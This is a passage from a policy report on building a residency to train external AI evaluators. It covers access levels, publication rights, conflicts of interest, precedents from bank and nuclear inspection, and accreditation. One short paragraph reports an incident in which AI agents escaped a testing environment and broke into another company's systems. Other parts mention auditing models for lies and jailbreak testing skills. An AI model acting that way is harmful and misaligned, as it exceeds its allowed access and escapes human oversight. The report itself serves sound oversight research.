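This comparison is somewhat unfair to AI, because an audit contains many pieces of work, while an operation is only one part of a patient's care. *Who Should Run Advanced AI Evaluations* (2024) estimates that, within an audit, one person might need one to four weeks to document a company's risk management, and another one or two weeks to evaluate the evidence and make recommendations. The Frontier Model Forum describes other tasks that a trainee could finish faster than a whole audit, such as re-running a developer's test to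 see whether the result holds, or checking whether a biology test measures the ability to make a weapon or just general knowledge.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) proposes a pilot in which two auditors would spend three months, or about 1,000 hours between them, checking how well a developer's staff understand its research contributions. The paper allows 132 hours of staff time for 90-minute meetings with four staff each, which implies 22 meetings. A trainee could treat each meeting as a separate case. By preparing for each one, asking some of the questions and writing up the result, the trainee would get 22 rounds of practice, though a logbook might record only one audit.

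A small unit of work could reasonably count as a case if the trainee makes a decision, someone checks it, and the trainee finds out whether it was right. Labelling 500 transcripts would not count if nobody reviewed the labels, but re-running a developer's test would if the trainee had to decide whether a different result was a real discrepancy or noise.

Twenty small cases can also be worth much less than twenty if they resemble one another. For n cases whose outcomes correlate by ρ, the number of independent cases that would provide the same evidence about a trainee's skill is:

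n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

If a trainee runs the same test on 20 versions of one model and the outcomes correlate by 0.5, the 20 runs provide about as much evidence as two unrelated cases. A logbook should therefore require variety in models, types of harm and hosts, as well as a minimum number of cases.

Small cases also don't teach trainees to connect the parts of an audit. A trainee might check twenty test results well and still be unable to say whether together they justify releasing a model. The residency could require 40 or 50 small cases and at least two complete audits, from the first conversation about scope to the published report. Those numbers are guesses that a programme could adjust after seeing how its first trainees perform.

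### What developers let outsiders see

Even this number of cases assumes that developers give evaluators enough time and access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) surveyed current practice in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* and found that outside evaluators often had only days. Apollo Research and UK AISI, for example, had less than a week to evaluate Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some assessments last more than 20 business days. Longer periods let evaluators design new tests and fix broken ones, but they take up the developer's staff time and can delay a release.

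A supervisor with only five days to test a model may have to limit trainees to watching. The trainees could repeat the tests after the model's release and compare their conclusions with the published ones.

Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access. The last column of the table adds what a trainee might be able to practise at each.

| Level | What the evaluator gets | What a trainee could practise |
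|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Can query the model and read its outputs, with minimal background information | Writing tests, red-teaming, grading answers |
| AL2, grey-box | Some internal data, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible words, and substantial information | Drawing out a model's full abilities, comparing results with the developer's own |
| AL3, white-box | Full access to the model's internal activity, the ability to train it further, and comprehensive information | Looking for hidden abilities, judging the whole case for safety |

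More access helps with some tasks more than others. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained small neural networks to act as auditors. They varied each network's size, its access to the internals of the audited model and the number of queries it could make, then measured its performance.

One task was to estimate how differently a model treated two groups of people. Across 1,650 small models, the number of queries and the size of the auditing network mattered more than internal access to the model. Internal access was decisive in another task, where the auditor had to detect when a developer had passed off a model's response to a different input as its answer to the auditor's query. The last task was to detect lies by four large language models. The first layer of internal access was crucial, but deeper access did not always help with kinds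 of lies the auditor had not seen in training.

The audits were simulated, mostly on very small models, and Goyal and colleagues note that a better auditing method might do more with the same resources. But the results suggest that a residency could teach some skills without the deepest access. A trainee at a bank could learn to audit a lending model for unequal treatment through ordinary queries, given enough of them. Learning to catch a developer that manipulates its answers would require internal access, at least for part of the training.

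There is no common contract covering these questions, so developers usually negotiate separate terms with each evaluator, and the public rarely sees them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access, which Charnock and colleagues consider too vague. A standard called AEF-1 goes further and sets minimum operating conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access for evaluators to assess the characteristics they are testing. A red team checking whether a chatbot gives dangerous advice might therefore need only to query it, while a team looking for concealed abilities would need more access.

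Charnock and colleagues object that neither document sets out concretely when each kind of access is necessary. Even so, a shared standard should reduce the time evaluators and developers spend negotiating. A residency could start from AEF-1 and add terms for trainees covering which systems they may use, who supervises them on site, what they may keep in their portfolios, and what happens if the developer withdraws access during a placement.

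Developers are likely to resist hosting trainees, because each one is another person who could leak secrets. The Frontier Model Forum's report advises giving assessors only the minimum information they need, which makes it hard to justify including someone who is there to learn. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI feared that embedded evaluators could take proprietary information to rivals. The measures under discussion included having company employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators from being embedded at one company while working at another.

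The embedded arrangements of autumn 2026 give experienced evaluators more time than pre-release testing usually did. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week on-site review of OpenAI's own alignment tests, which is about the right length for one case. But NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) and Mowshowitz both describe the pilot as more restrictive than promised.

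Outside investigators can also face tight restrictions after an incident. When OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. Goyal and colleagues report that they had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any non-public information from their report. A trainee who joined such an investigation would learn to work within these restrictions, but might come to see them as normal.

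### Who decides what evaluators may publish

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. Reuters then reported, citing two people familiar with the talks, that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish.

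The agreement that followed between Apollo Research and OpenAI was a compromise. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can tell readers so and explain how that limits its conclusions. Mowshowitz reports that some former OpenAI safety researchers found the pilot's conditions unacceptable.

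METR had a similar right when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its own findings depended on the redacted material. Anthropic said the redactions were aimed at confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Even if that is true of every redaction, readers could still be unable to check METR's reasoning, because the facts that reveal how fast a company is progressing may also reveal how it does so.

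Confidentiality makes it harder for trainees to prove what they can do. A doctoral student can show an employer a thesis, whereas a trainee's best work might be a finding that the developer removed from a report. The residency could keep a sealed portfolio that its committee inspects on site and give employers a short statement of what the trainee did and how well. Hosts would have to agree to this before the placement, since they would have little reason to agree later.

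### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press reported the dispute in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

OpenAI attributed the dismissals to a "breach of trust". The company said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

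The researchers dispute that account and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak believed the company objected to the manner of communicating with METR, and replied that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Public information does not settle who is right, so a residency would have to prepare for both possibilities. If OpenAI is right, even experienced researchers can break the rules on sensitive information, and a trainee a few months into a placement could easily do the same. If the researchers are right, a trainee could lose a post for being candid with an outside evaluator.

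The host could give trainees a written list of what they may discuss with which evaluators, and name someone who will answer questions about it within a day. Those answers should be in writing so that nobody can reinterpret them later. If the host accuses a trainee of a breach, it could suspend the trainee's access at once, but someone outside the host should investigate before the trainee loses the post. The stipend should continue during the investigation.

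Evaluators have asked for similar protection. In September, the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, published a letter on how developers should treat embedded evaluators. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026) reports that the forum demands freedom to publish, immunity from retaliation, access to the company's board, and the same access to systems, data and tools that the company's own assessors have. The letter's signatories include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. A trainee who raised a concern would need this immunity more than a senior evaluator, because the trainee would have fewer savings and no established reputation.

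### When trainees hope to work for the developer

A trainee's best job offer may come from the company whose model the trainee is testing. Over a third of Anthropic's fellows, for example, have joined Anthropic. Hoping for such an offer could make a trainee a worse evaluator even if they falsify nothing. They might stop searching for flaws a little early, rate a borderline flaw as minor, or leave a supervisor's objection unchallenged.

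Koivula and Tlaie compare evaluators who later join the companies they assessed with regulators who take jobs in the industry they used to oversee. They also warn about evaluators who hold shares in a developer or rely on a single company for contracts. Their example is Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company it audited, and overlooked signs of fraud there. They cite research showing that such incentives biased financial auditors' findings in management's favour. Trainees have less power to suppress a finding than Andersen's partners had, but they may find it harder to resist pressure.

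Personal ties can weaken an evaluator's independence, as money can. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is too close to Anthropic to check it, has too few staff and holds no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. The essay quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges notes that the rules for accountants would generally treat an auditor who had lived with or dated the people under audit as having a conflict of interest. METR's reviews show that it can still criticise Anthropic in public, but a residency that recruited from the same social circle would reproduce these ties among new evaluators.

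The simplest remedy is for a nonprofit or government body, rather than the developer, to employ the trainees and pay their stipends. The developer could comment on a trainee's work but not decide on promotion. Anthropic already holds that independent evaluators should not own equity in the company they evaluate, and a residency could apply the same rule to trainees. Outside employment would remove the developer's direct power over a trainee's income, but trainees could still be influenced by the hope of a later job there.

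Rotation weakens a trainee's attachment to any one host. Koivula and Tlaie recommend rotating assessors who work with a single AI company after a set period, as Britain requires for auditors of listed companies. A trainee who moved from one developer to a competitor would learn how differently the two companies handle the same problem, but developers fear this kind of movement. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge the risk that evaluators who review several companies could unintentionally pass on what they know. Moving trainees from a developer to a hospital or a government institute, rather than to a rival, would avoid most of this problem but lose some useful comparison.

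Cooling-off periods restrict where an evaluator can work next. Brundage and colleagues recommend them for moves in both directions between companies and audit roles. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods and conflict disclosures among the protocols for its pilot. Under a strict rule, a trainee who had placements at three developers might have to avoid all three for a year after graduating. That would rule out much of the industry, and good applicants might choose a fellowship instead.

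A narrower rule may be enough for people who never sign a release decision. Trainees could agree not to discuss jobs with a host during the placement or for six months afterwards, but could still apply to other developers. They would have to report any approach from the host, and a colleague would recheck their recent findings if they later joined it.

A right to publish lets outsiders see whether an evaluation was too lenient. Trainees probably shouldn't be able to publish a developer's confidential information on their own authority. But they could have the right to add a dissenting note to the team's report, subject to the same redactions as the rest, and to tell readers that the note exists even if the developer redacts its contents.

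### Training without depending on a developer

A government institute could employ trainees, pay supervisors and negotiate access once for everyone. UK AISI already tests models before release and would be an obvious host. It does not need to win contracts from developers, and trainees there could work on several companies' models without moving between companies.

However, governments have their own interests. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reports that officials at the US government's AI testing centre, a division of the Commerce Department that is meant to be independent, were asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. A trainee there might face pressure to go easy on a favoured company or to find fault with an unpopular one.

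Government funding doesn't guarantee that the rules for access will be public either. In August 2026, leading developers agreed to a voluntary framework under which the US government can review their most advanced models. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, including the list of "trusted partners" who get early access. Without seeing those terms, the organisers of a residency could not know whether their trainees would be allowed to take part.

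Private evaluators also have political problems. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some have been attacked for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has funded much AI safety work. Placing trainees with several kinds of host would make a residency less vulnerable to a change of government or to hostility towards one movement.

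Trainees don't need permission to work with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. They can examine the models' internal activity, retrain them and remove their safeguards. The four language models in Goyal and colleagues' lie-detection task were open-weight. A university can offer the same work, so access to a model's internals is not in itself an argument for a residency.

Trainees who work with a downloaded model do not see who at the company decided to release it, which warnings staff raised or whether anyone acts on the monitors' alerts. Apollo Research argues that many risks depend as much on these procedures and controls as on the model, and that some of the worst could arise while a company uses a model internally, before any release. Open-weight models are therefore best for the early months, when trainees are learning methods and their mistakes should do little harm.

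Secure rooms could give trainees some of that missing experience. Brundage and colleagues point to corporate mergers, where buyers examine a company's secrets in "clean rooms" and the people who see those secrets are kept out of decisions where they could create a conflict. A developer could let a trainee read an internal risk report in such a room, on a monitored computer, and require any notes to stay there. Charnock and colleagues suggest similar controls from other industries, including accounts that expire automatically and access limited to what each role requires. A supervisor would have to be in the room too, so that the trainee could discuss the report with someone.

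Software can also provide secure access, letting an evaluator test a model without seeing its weights while keeping the tests hidden from the developer. According to Brundage and colleagues, OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy tools, has tried this with Anthropic and UK AISI, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) drew on 39 experts to consider how such access could work more broadly. Google supported the project, which illustrates how hard it is to find funding for this subject from anyone but a developer.

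### Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners

Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners, both older professions, work as outsiders inside private businesses for years at a time. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at nuclear power plants since the late 1970s. The inspectors have offices on site, can enter the plant without notice and report to the NRC rather than the plant's owner. Banking regulators keep teams of examiners at the largest American banks. Amodei cited these examiners as a precedent when he proposed embedding evaluators in AI companies.

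Nuclear inspectors and bank examiners both train partly on the job. New NRC inspectors take courses on reactor technology, practise on simulators, accompany qualified inspectors and face an oral board before they can work alone. This can take up to two years. Assistant bank examiners usually need three to five years to earn their commission. Until then, they join examinations of real banks and review individual loans or controls, while a commissioned examiner is responsible for the whole examination.

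Bank examination is the best precedent for an AI residency inside commercial companies. Trainee examiners work on small cases with real confidential records and take on more responsibility as they gain experience, so commercial secrecy does not have to prevent training.

| | Nuclear inspectors | Bank examiners | Embedded AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right of entry | By law | By law | By agreement with the developer |
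| Who pays | Mostly the plants, through fees to the NRC | Often the banks, through fees to a regulator | Varies, with no common scheme |
| Who chooses the people | The NRC | The regulator | The evaluator, after the developer has chosen the evaluator |
| Rotation | Traditionally after at most seven years at a plant | Often after about five years for the lead examiner at a large bank | No common rule |
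| Later employment | Federal conflict-of-interest rules | One-year ban on joining the bank for its senior examiners | Terms differ between agreements |

The law explains most of the difference. A bank can't refuse an assistant examiner just because it would prefer someone more experienced. It can also speak fairly freely, because examiners who disclose what they learn can face criminal penalties. With a trainee from a nonprofit, an AI developer's only assurance is a contract, and the trainee could not afford to be sued for breaking it.

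Bank regulators usually keep their examination reports secret, whereas AI evaluators want to publish their findings. The public tolerates this secrecy because regulators can order a bank to change its behaviour. Evaluators who can't give such orders have to rely on publication for influence, so adopting the same confidentiality without the regulators' powers would leave them without either source of influence.

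Inspectors who work on site can still miss problems, and the problems they find may go unfixed. The NRC had resident inspectors at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while acid ate a football-sized hole into the lid of the reactor vessel. Workers discovered the hole in 2002. After Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve concluded that its supervisors had not fully appreciated the bank's weaknesses and had not done enough to make it fix the ones they found. Either case would suit the model residency's incident discussions.

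Legislators could give an AI residency a similar footing. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should increase the supply of cases, and a future law could let auditors bring supervised trainees, with penalties for leaks and protection against retaliation. Until then, every placement at a developer depends on the developer's consent. A residency opening in 2027 would be safer basing its trainees at government institutes, independent evaluators and organisations that use AI, and treating time inside a developer as a valuable extra that it could lose at short notice.

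## Accreditation and certification while methods keep changing

If a residency placed its trainees with government institutes, banks and hospitals, each would get different experience during the year, and employers would have trouble telling what any of them had learned. Medicine handles this problem by accrediting training programmes. Nobody accredits programmes for AI evaluators, and a sceptic could reasonably see that as a reason not to start a residency.

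### What accreditation does for hospital residencies

ACGME's rules on supervision, teaching and assessment set a minimum for every programme, so a hospital can't call a job a residency just because it employs junior doctors. ACGME checks compliance by collecting data from programmes every year, surveying residents anonymously and sending inspectors to some hospitals.

Accreditation also gets a doctor's training recognised elsewhere. American states generally require at least a year of accredited training before they license a doctor, and specialty boards normally let only graduates of accredited programmes take their exams. A hospital in Oregon can therefore hire a doctor who trained in Alabama without investigating the programme.

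ACGME can also close a bad programme or threaten to. In 2003, it moved to withdraw accreditation from the internal medicine programme at Johns Hopkins Hospital, one of the most famous in the country, for breaking limits on working hours. It reversed the decision after the hospital changed its schedules. In 2019, it decided to withdraw accreditation from the University of New Mexico's neurosurgery programme, whose residents had to finish their training elsewhere. Hospitals take the threat seriously partly because Medicare pays only for residents in approved programmes.

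Accreditation does not make programmes equally good. The residencies in Asch's study of obstetricians were presumably all accredited, yet their graduates' complication rates differed widely. One accredited AI residency could likewise be much worse than another.

### Hospitals trained residents for decades without it

National accreditation came long after the first American residencies:

| Year | What happened |
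|---|---|
| 1889 | Johns Hopkins Hospital opens and begins to train residents |
| 1914 | The American Medical Association (AMA) publishes a list of hospitals suitable for internships, shorter posts for new doctors |
| 1916 | Ophthalmologists found the first American specialty board |
| 1927 | The AMA publishes its first list of approved residencies |
| 1950s | Joint committees of the AMA and specialty bodies begin to review programmes in each specialty |
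| 1981 | ACGME takes over accreditation |

Medical residencies existed for 38 years before any national body approved them, and for 92 years before ACGME was founded. A funder can open an AI residency without waiting for an accreditor. Waiting might make accreditation worse, because the people writing the standards would have no programmes to study.

The first residencies had support that an AI programme would lack. Many states already licensed doctors by 1889, so a resident's basic qualification did not depend on the hospital. Most doctors at the time never did a residency, so there were few residents, and an employer who wanted to know about one could write to a well-known professor at Johns Hopkins. Reputation became a less reliable guide as more hospitals began to offer posts, some of them mainly to get cheap labour. The early residencies also look better in hindsight than they were,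 because people remember Johns Hopkins and not the hospitals that taught residents badly.

A single AI residency with eight trainees would be roughly where Johns Hopkins was in 1889. Its graduates could rely on their supervisors' reputations, much as MATS fellows already rely on the programme's. Reputation would no longer be enough if 20 organisations started residencies of varying quality, or if a regulator in Illinois had to decide whether a graduate was a "competent" auditor. The history shows that a residency can begin without accreditation, but not that many residencies could do without it.

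Medicine's history also suggests certifying individuals before accrediting programmes. Ophthalmologists were examining individual doctors about a decade before the AMA approved any residencies. Testing a person is usually easier than inspecting every place that might have trained them, and a board that examines individuals can later see which programmes' graduates tend to fail.

### What practitioners agree on

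An exam for AI evaluators would require some agreement about what to test. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, and the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit, looked for such agreement in 15 interviews, which Groves and colleagues reported in July 2025. The interviewees agreed on three areas of competence: technical knowledge, law and policy, and risk management. They thought one person was unlikely to have deep expertise in all three, and preferred a team of specialists to a group of generalists.

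This complicates certifying individuals. A resident could pass an exam in all three areas and still know too little about any of them to lead that part of an audit. A residency could instead train specialists together, so that a lawyer and a programmer learn to explain their findings to each other. Groves and colleagues count that kind of translation as a separate skill.

The interviewees disagreed, however, about how to describe the work itself. Some with a background in financial services insisted that "audit" has a precise regulatory meaning, while others used it as a convenient word with clients. They also disagreed about who should certify practitioners, and many suggested their own organisation. But most wanted a government or a national accreditation scheme to support whatever system emerged.

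Interviewees worried that certificates would go out of date because AI or the law had changed. One said that the methods for evaluating AI agents were "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. The same person thought a certificate had to be general enough to stay meaningful as the field changed, but precise enough to mean something. The holder of a very general certificate might feel qualified to assess a medical or financial system without knowing the rules of that sector.

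Experienced evaluators may see no reason to get certified, since their clients already trust them. Groves and colleagues note that if only newcomers take the exam, a certificate could become a sign that its holder lacks experience. That would do little harm to residency graduates, who are newcomers anyway. But an accreditor that required every supervisor to be certified could exclude some of the field's best teachers.

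### Britain starts with individuals

The British government has gone further than most in trying to create a profession. In its September 2025 roadmap, DSIT considered three ways to raise the quality of AI assurance:

- It could support the certification or registration of individuals who show the necessary skills.
- It could support certification of the processes that assurance firms use, such as a particular method for auditing bias.
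- It could support the accreditation of assurance firms themselves.

DSIT chose the first and judged that the market was not yet mature enough for the other two. Firms offer such different services that it would be hard to write one set of requirements for all of them. Certifying a process could imply a consensus that doesn't exist, and could discourage firms from improving a method once they had paid to certify it. Certification can also be slow. DSIT cites a survey in which certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, took six months to a year on average.

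DSIT thought it was too early to set up a regulated professional body, even for individuals. It suggested that certification might begin with AI auditors, whose work is relatively mature, and announced a consortium to do the preparatory work.

DSIT's research with the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, found that assurance firms relied on training auditors in-house because outside courses were expensive and had little practical use. It also found that aspiring auditors had no clear route into the work. These findings are evidence of demand for the kind of practical training a residency would offer, but they don't show that in-house training produces good auditors.

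Some accreditation of organisations was already under way. In September 2025, UKAS reported that seven certification bodies had nearly completed its pilot for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for how an organisation manages AI, and that 12 more were still applying. UKAS was conducting witnessed assessments, in which an accreditor watches a certification body's auditors at work, in Britain, the United States, China and India. An accreditor of residencies could similarly watch supervisors with their trainees. In November, the British Standards Institution became the first body that UKAS accredited to certify organisations against the standard (BSI, 2025).

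The government launched the promised consortium in June 2026, for an initial period of one year. BCS, the chartered institute for IT, leads it. The other members include UKAS, BSI, the National Physical Laboratory and the Ada Lovelace Institute. According to BCS's *AI assurance leading a new profession responsibly*, the consortium should produce these things in its first year:

- A skills and competencies framework, including possible routes from neighbouring fields such as cybersecurity and internal audit.
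- A voluntary code of ethics and a process for registering the people who adopt it.
- Requirements for the information that assurance providers need from their clients.
- Recommendations on data standards and on making the British framework work abroad.
- Recommendations on how the profession should grow, including whether it should certify its members or register them.

Certification and registration give employers different information. DSIT describes certification as a way to develop expertise in a particular subject, while registration means an industry authority has assessed someone's existing skills and experience against professional standards. A residency's records of supervised work would be particularly useful for registration.

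techUK's *One year on* (2026), the programme for an event on 28 September, describes the consortium's work on the code and the framework as still under way. It also says that the sector still had no agreed competency framework and no professional body to uphold standards, while investors, insurers and purchasers were increasingly asking for assurance.

Four days earlier, Emma Logan, deputy president of BCS, had compared AI assurance with medicine, where society requires years of training because bad judgement can ruin lives. *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'* (O'Sullivan, 2026) reports that four out of five BCS members surveyed wanted recognised training or certification in ethics. BCS would probably gain members and influence from a new profession, so its enthusiasm is weak evidence that the profession is needed. Logan also acknowledged that career routes were still developing.

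One certification scheme for individuals has already gained official recognition. In September 2025, DSIT wrote that no organisation accredited by UKAS offered a certificate in AI assurance. PECB (2026), a certification company, says that UKAS accredited it on 18 August 2026 to certify people as lead implementers and lead auditors under ISO/IEC 42001, and that it was the only body in the world with such an accreditation from UKAS.

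This recognition is narrow because the standard covers how an organisation manages AI, not what a model can do. One interviewee told Groves and colleagues that a company could meet some of its criteria with very little work or an enormous amount, with room to "build a Walmart between the two". A certified lead auditor may be good at checking whether a bank has a process for reviewing its models but unable to tell whether the review was any good.

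The accreditation also covers only PECB's certificates, not the courses or jobs in which people learn the work. A residency opening in 2027 could match its activities to the British framework if the consortium finishes on time, but it couldn't promise graduates a recognised qualification in testing models. It probably shouldn't issue one itself, because an organisation that certifies its own students has a reason to pass them. ISO/IEC 17024, the standard UKAS applied to PECB, treats combining training and certification in this way as a threat to impartiality.

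### A proposal to audit the auditors

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed a more ambitious system for the people who audit the most advanced AI companies. It would combine a tiered accreditation programme with an oversight body that could revoke the credential.

The foundation tier would certify that an auditor understands AI systems, audit methods and ethics. An auditor could then add endorsements in specialties such as capability evaluation, alignment, cybersecurity or biosecurity. An organisation could gain accreditation if it employed people with these credentials and had a sound system for managing quality. Governments might then require accreditation for some contracts.

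Under the proposal, people without accreditation could still take part in audits in restricted roles, such as technical analysis, and learn while an accredited auditor remained accountable. Brundage and colleagues also want to offer extra training to graduate students, postdoctoral researchers and professors, many of whom already have the technical skills. They call this pool of talent "impossible to ignore". Their plan would therefore add practical experience to academic training, as medicine does.

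The oversight body would resemble the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after Enron collapsed. It would be a nonprofit outside the civil service, so that it could pay enough to recruit experts, but a government would approve its standards. It could inspect auditors, fine them and revoke their accreditation. To inspect an auditor, it could have a second auditor repeat an audit with the same access, then compare their conclusions.

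The PCAOB's record shows why credentialed professionals still need their work inspected. It found that auditors had not gathered enough evidence for their opinions in 46 percent of the audits it reviewed in 2023 and 39 percent in 2024. It chooses many audits because they look risky, so the failure rate across all audits is probably lower. Still, the firms were all registered, and most of the people who signed the opinions would have been licensed accountants.

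Such a body for AI would need legislation and may never be built. Its model, the PCAOB, is itself politically vulnerable. The US House of Representatives voted in 2025 to abolish it, although that provision did not become law. Brundage and colleagues suggest that companies, insurers and philanthropists could meanwhile pay for independent reports on audit quality, at least every quarter. One measure would be how often different auditors reach similar conclusions from the same evidence.

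The industry could also end up controlling its own overseer. Several contributors to the proposal work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which an accreditation programme would presumably have to assess. The paper partly addresses this by recommending that many of the body's board members come from outside both the AI and auditing industries, and that several governments help appoint them.

### What today's certificates test

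Several companies and professional associations already sell certificates in auditing or attacking AI systems. The table compares five of these certificates by what candidates must do to earn them. Providers revise their exams often, and the table describes the versions offered in 2025.

| Certificate | What the candidate does | What a pass suggests |
|---|---|---|
| AI Governance Professional, from the privacy association IAPP | Answers 100 multiple-choice questions | Knows the main laws, risks and principles of AI governance |
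| Advanced in AI Audit, from the IT auditors' association ISACA | Answers 90 multiple-choice questions, after qualifying as an auditor | Knows how to audit the use of AI in an organisation |
| ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor, from PECB | Passes a written exam and documents professional experience | Can check a company's management of AI against the standard |
| Certified AI/ML Pentester, from the SecOps Group | Attacks AI applications in a four-hour practical exam | Can find familiar weaknesses quickly |
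| Certified AI Security Professional, from Practical DevSecOps | Works on practical challenges for six hours, then has a day to write a report | Can find familiar weaknesses and document them |

An employer hiring a red-teamer should give more weight to the last two, because a person can define a jailbreak without being able to produce one. The first three are more relevant for someone who will review a bank's policies.

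None of the five exams requires the candidate to design a test for a new kind of harm, or to decide whether a developer's evidence supports a claim about safety. Both skills would be hard to test in an afternoon. An exam also can't show whether someone keeps a developer's secrets or stands up to the developer's objections over several weeks. A residency could still use the exams to save supervisors' time, for example by requiring trainees to pass one before their first placement.

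Older schemes in computer security combine exams with some control over the companies that employ the testers. CREST, a nonprofit founded in Britain in 2006, accredits security-testing companies and certifies individual testers at three levels, for which it suggests roughly 2,500, 6,000 and 10,000 hours of experience. A trainee who works 40 hours a week for 48 weeks gets 1,920 hours, so a one-year residency would fall short of the experience CREST suggests for its lowest level.

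CREST's accreditation is valuable largely because buyers ask for it. The Bank of England's CBEST scheme, for example, uses accredited companies to imitate real attackers against banks and other financial firms. An AI residency can't create that kind of demand by itself, but a regulator could create it by telling companies which evaluators' work it will accept.

Even a well-established exam can be compromised. In 2020, notes that appeared to describe the contents of CREST exams leaked online, and CREST suspended some of the exams while it investigated. Candidates who had seen the notes might have passed by remembering the answers. Trainees talk to one another, so an examiner who plants flaws in AI systems would face the same problem and need to keep making new ones.

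### What a tenfold rise in ability means for training

Leaks are one reason to keep changing an exam. A larger one is the speed of AI progress. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) reports that AI time horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. A time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that a model completes half the time. METR's tasks are largely about software. If the trend continues, the growth over a training programme is:

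growth = 2^(months ÷ 3.6)

| Programme | Length in months | Doublings | Growth in time horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| A five-month fellowship | 5 | 1.4 | 2.6 times |
| A one-year residency | 12 | 3.3 | 10 times |
| A two-year master's degree | 24 | 6.7 | 100 times |
| A three-year doctorate | 36 | 10 | 1,000 times |

The longer projections are especially doubtful because nobody knows whether the trend will last three years. But even the one-year figure would mean that trainees finish the programme testing very different systems from those they started with.

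These figures measure what AI models can do, not how quickly evaluators' skills lose their value. A tenfold rise in the time horizon doesn't make a trainee's knowledge a tenth as useful. A particular jailbreak might stop working the week after a trainee learns it, but the formula for a confidence interval stays the same when the model improves, and evaluators still need to check that a test environment has no open connection to the internet.

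Some skills may become more valuable as models improve. METR found that public models could reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on its harder tasks with checkable answers. Somebody has to do a task to find out how long it takes a person, and a 27-hour task takes more than three working days. If time horizons rose tenfold, each attempt would take 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks. Evaluators would then need faster ways to judge difficulty, which a trainee who had only learned to time people on short tasks would not know.

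One interviewee described evaluation methods for agents as 80 percent different from older ones, which comes closer to measuring the loss of skill. But this is one person's estimate of how much the methods differ, and methods that look very different can still rely on the same ability to ask what could make a result misleading.

Universities face the same problem, often over a longer period. They also tend to need months to approve a new course, although a lecturer can update the examples every term. A residency has an advantage because its hosts have to test the models they are using now. It could lose that advantage if an accreditor set a list of required tasks for trainees and revised it only every five years.

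Brundage and colleagues see this mismatch as one of the main dangers for auditing, because traditional standards change over years while AI can change within months. They propose keeping the goals of an audit general and lasting and letting the methods change. They also warn about Goodhart's law, the tendency of people to work towards a measure once it becomes a target. If a residency had to report how many jailbreaks each trainee found, for example, trainees would soon collect easy ones.

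### Credentials that can cope with change

One way to apply this idea to training is to accredit the supervision instead of the syllabus. An accreditor could require that:

- A supervisor has watched each trainee do every kind of work that the trainee may now do alone.
- No supervisor has more trainees than they can observe properly.
- Someone from outside the host takes part in decisions about promotion.
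- Trainees spend part of the year on recently released models.
- Trainees can report poor supervision to the accreditor without the host knowing.

None of these requirements mentions a particular test or tool, so they could probably stay the same for years. The same accreditor could cover a government institute and a hospital, even though their trainees do different work.

But rules about supervision are still rules about process, and a programme can satisfy them on paper while its supervisors rarely watch trainees work, a problem the Canadian specialist described in Healthy Debate. Inspectors would therefore need to interview trainees privately, compare supervisors' diaries with their reports and watch some of the supervision. A programme might also supervise its trainees closely but teach them outdated methods. To catch this, the accreditor could give a few trainees from each programme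 a new practical test every year.

Another option is to let certificates expire. CREST's last three years, and Groves and colleagues mention that British toxicologists must renew their registration every five. How long a certificate should last depends on how fast its contents go out of date. If a share d becomes obsolete each year, and the certificate should expire when only 70 percent is still current, its life in years is:

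life = ln(0.7) ÷ ln(1 − d)

| Share that becomes obsolete each year | Possible example | Life of the certificate |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | Statistics and experimental design | About 12 years |
| 10% | Secure test environments and logging | About 3 years |
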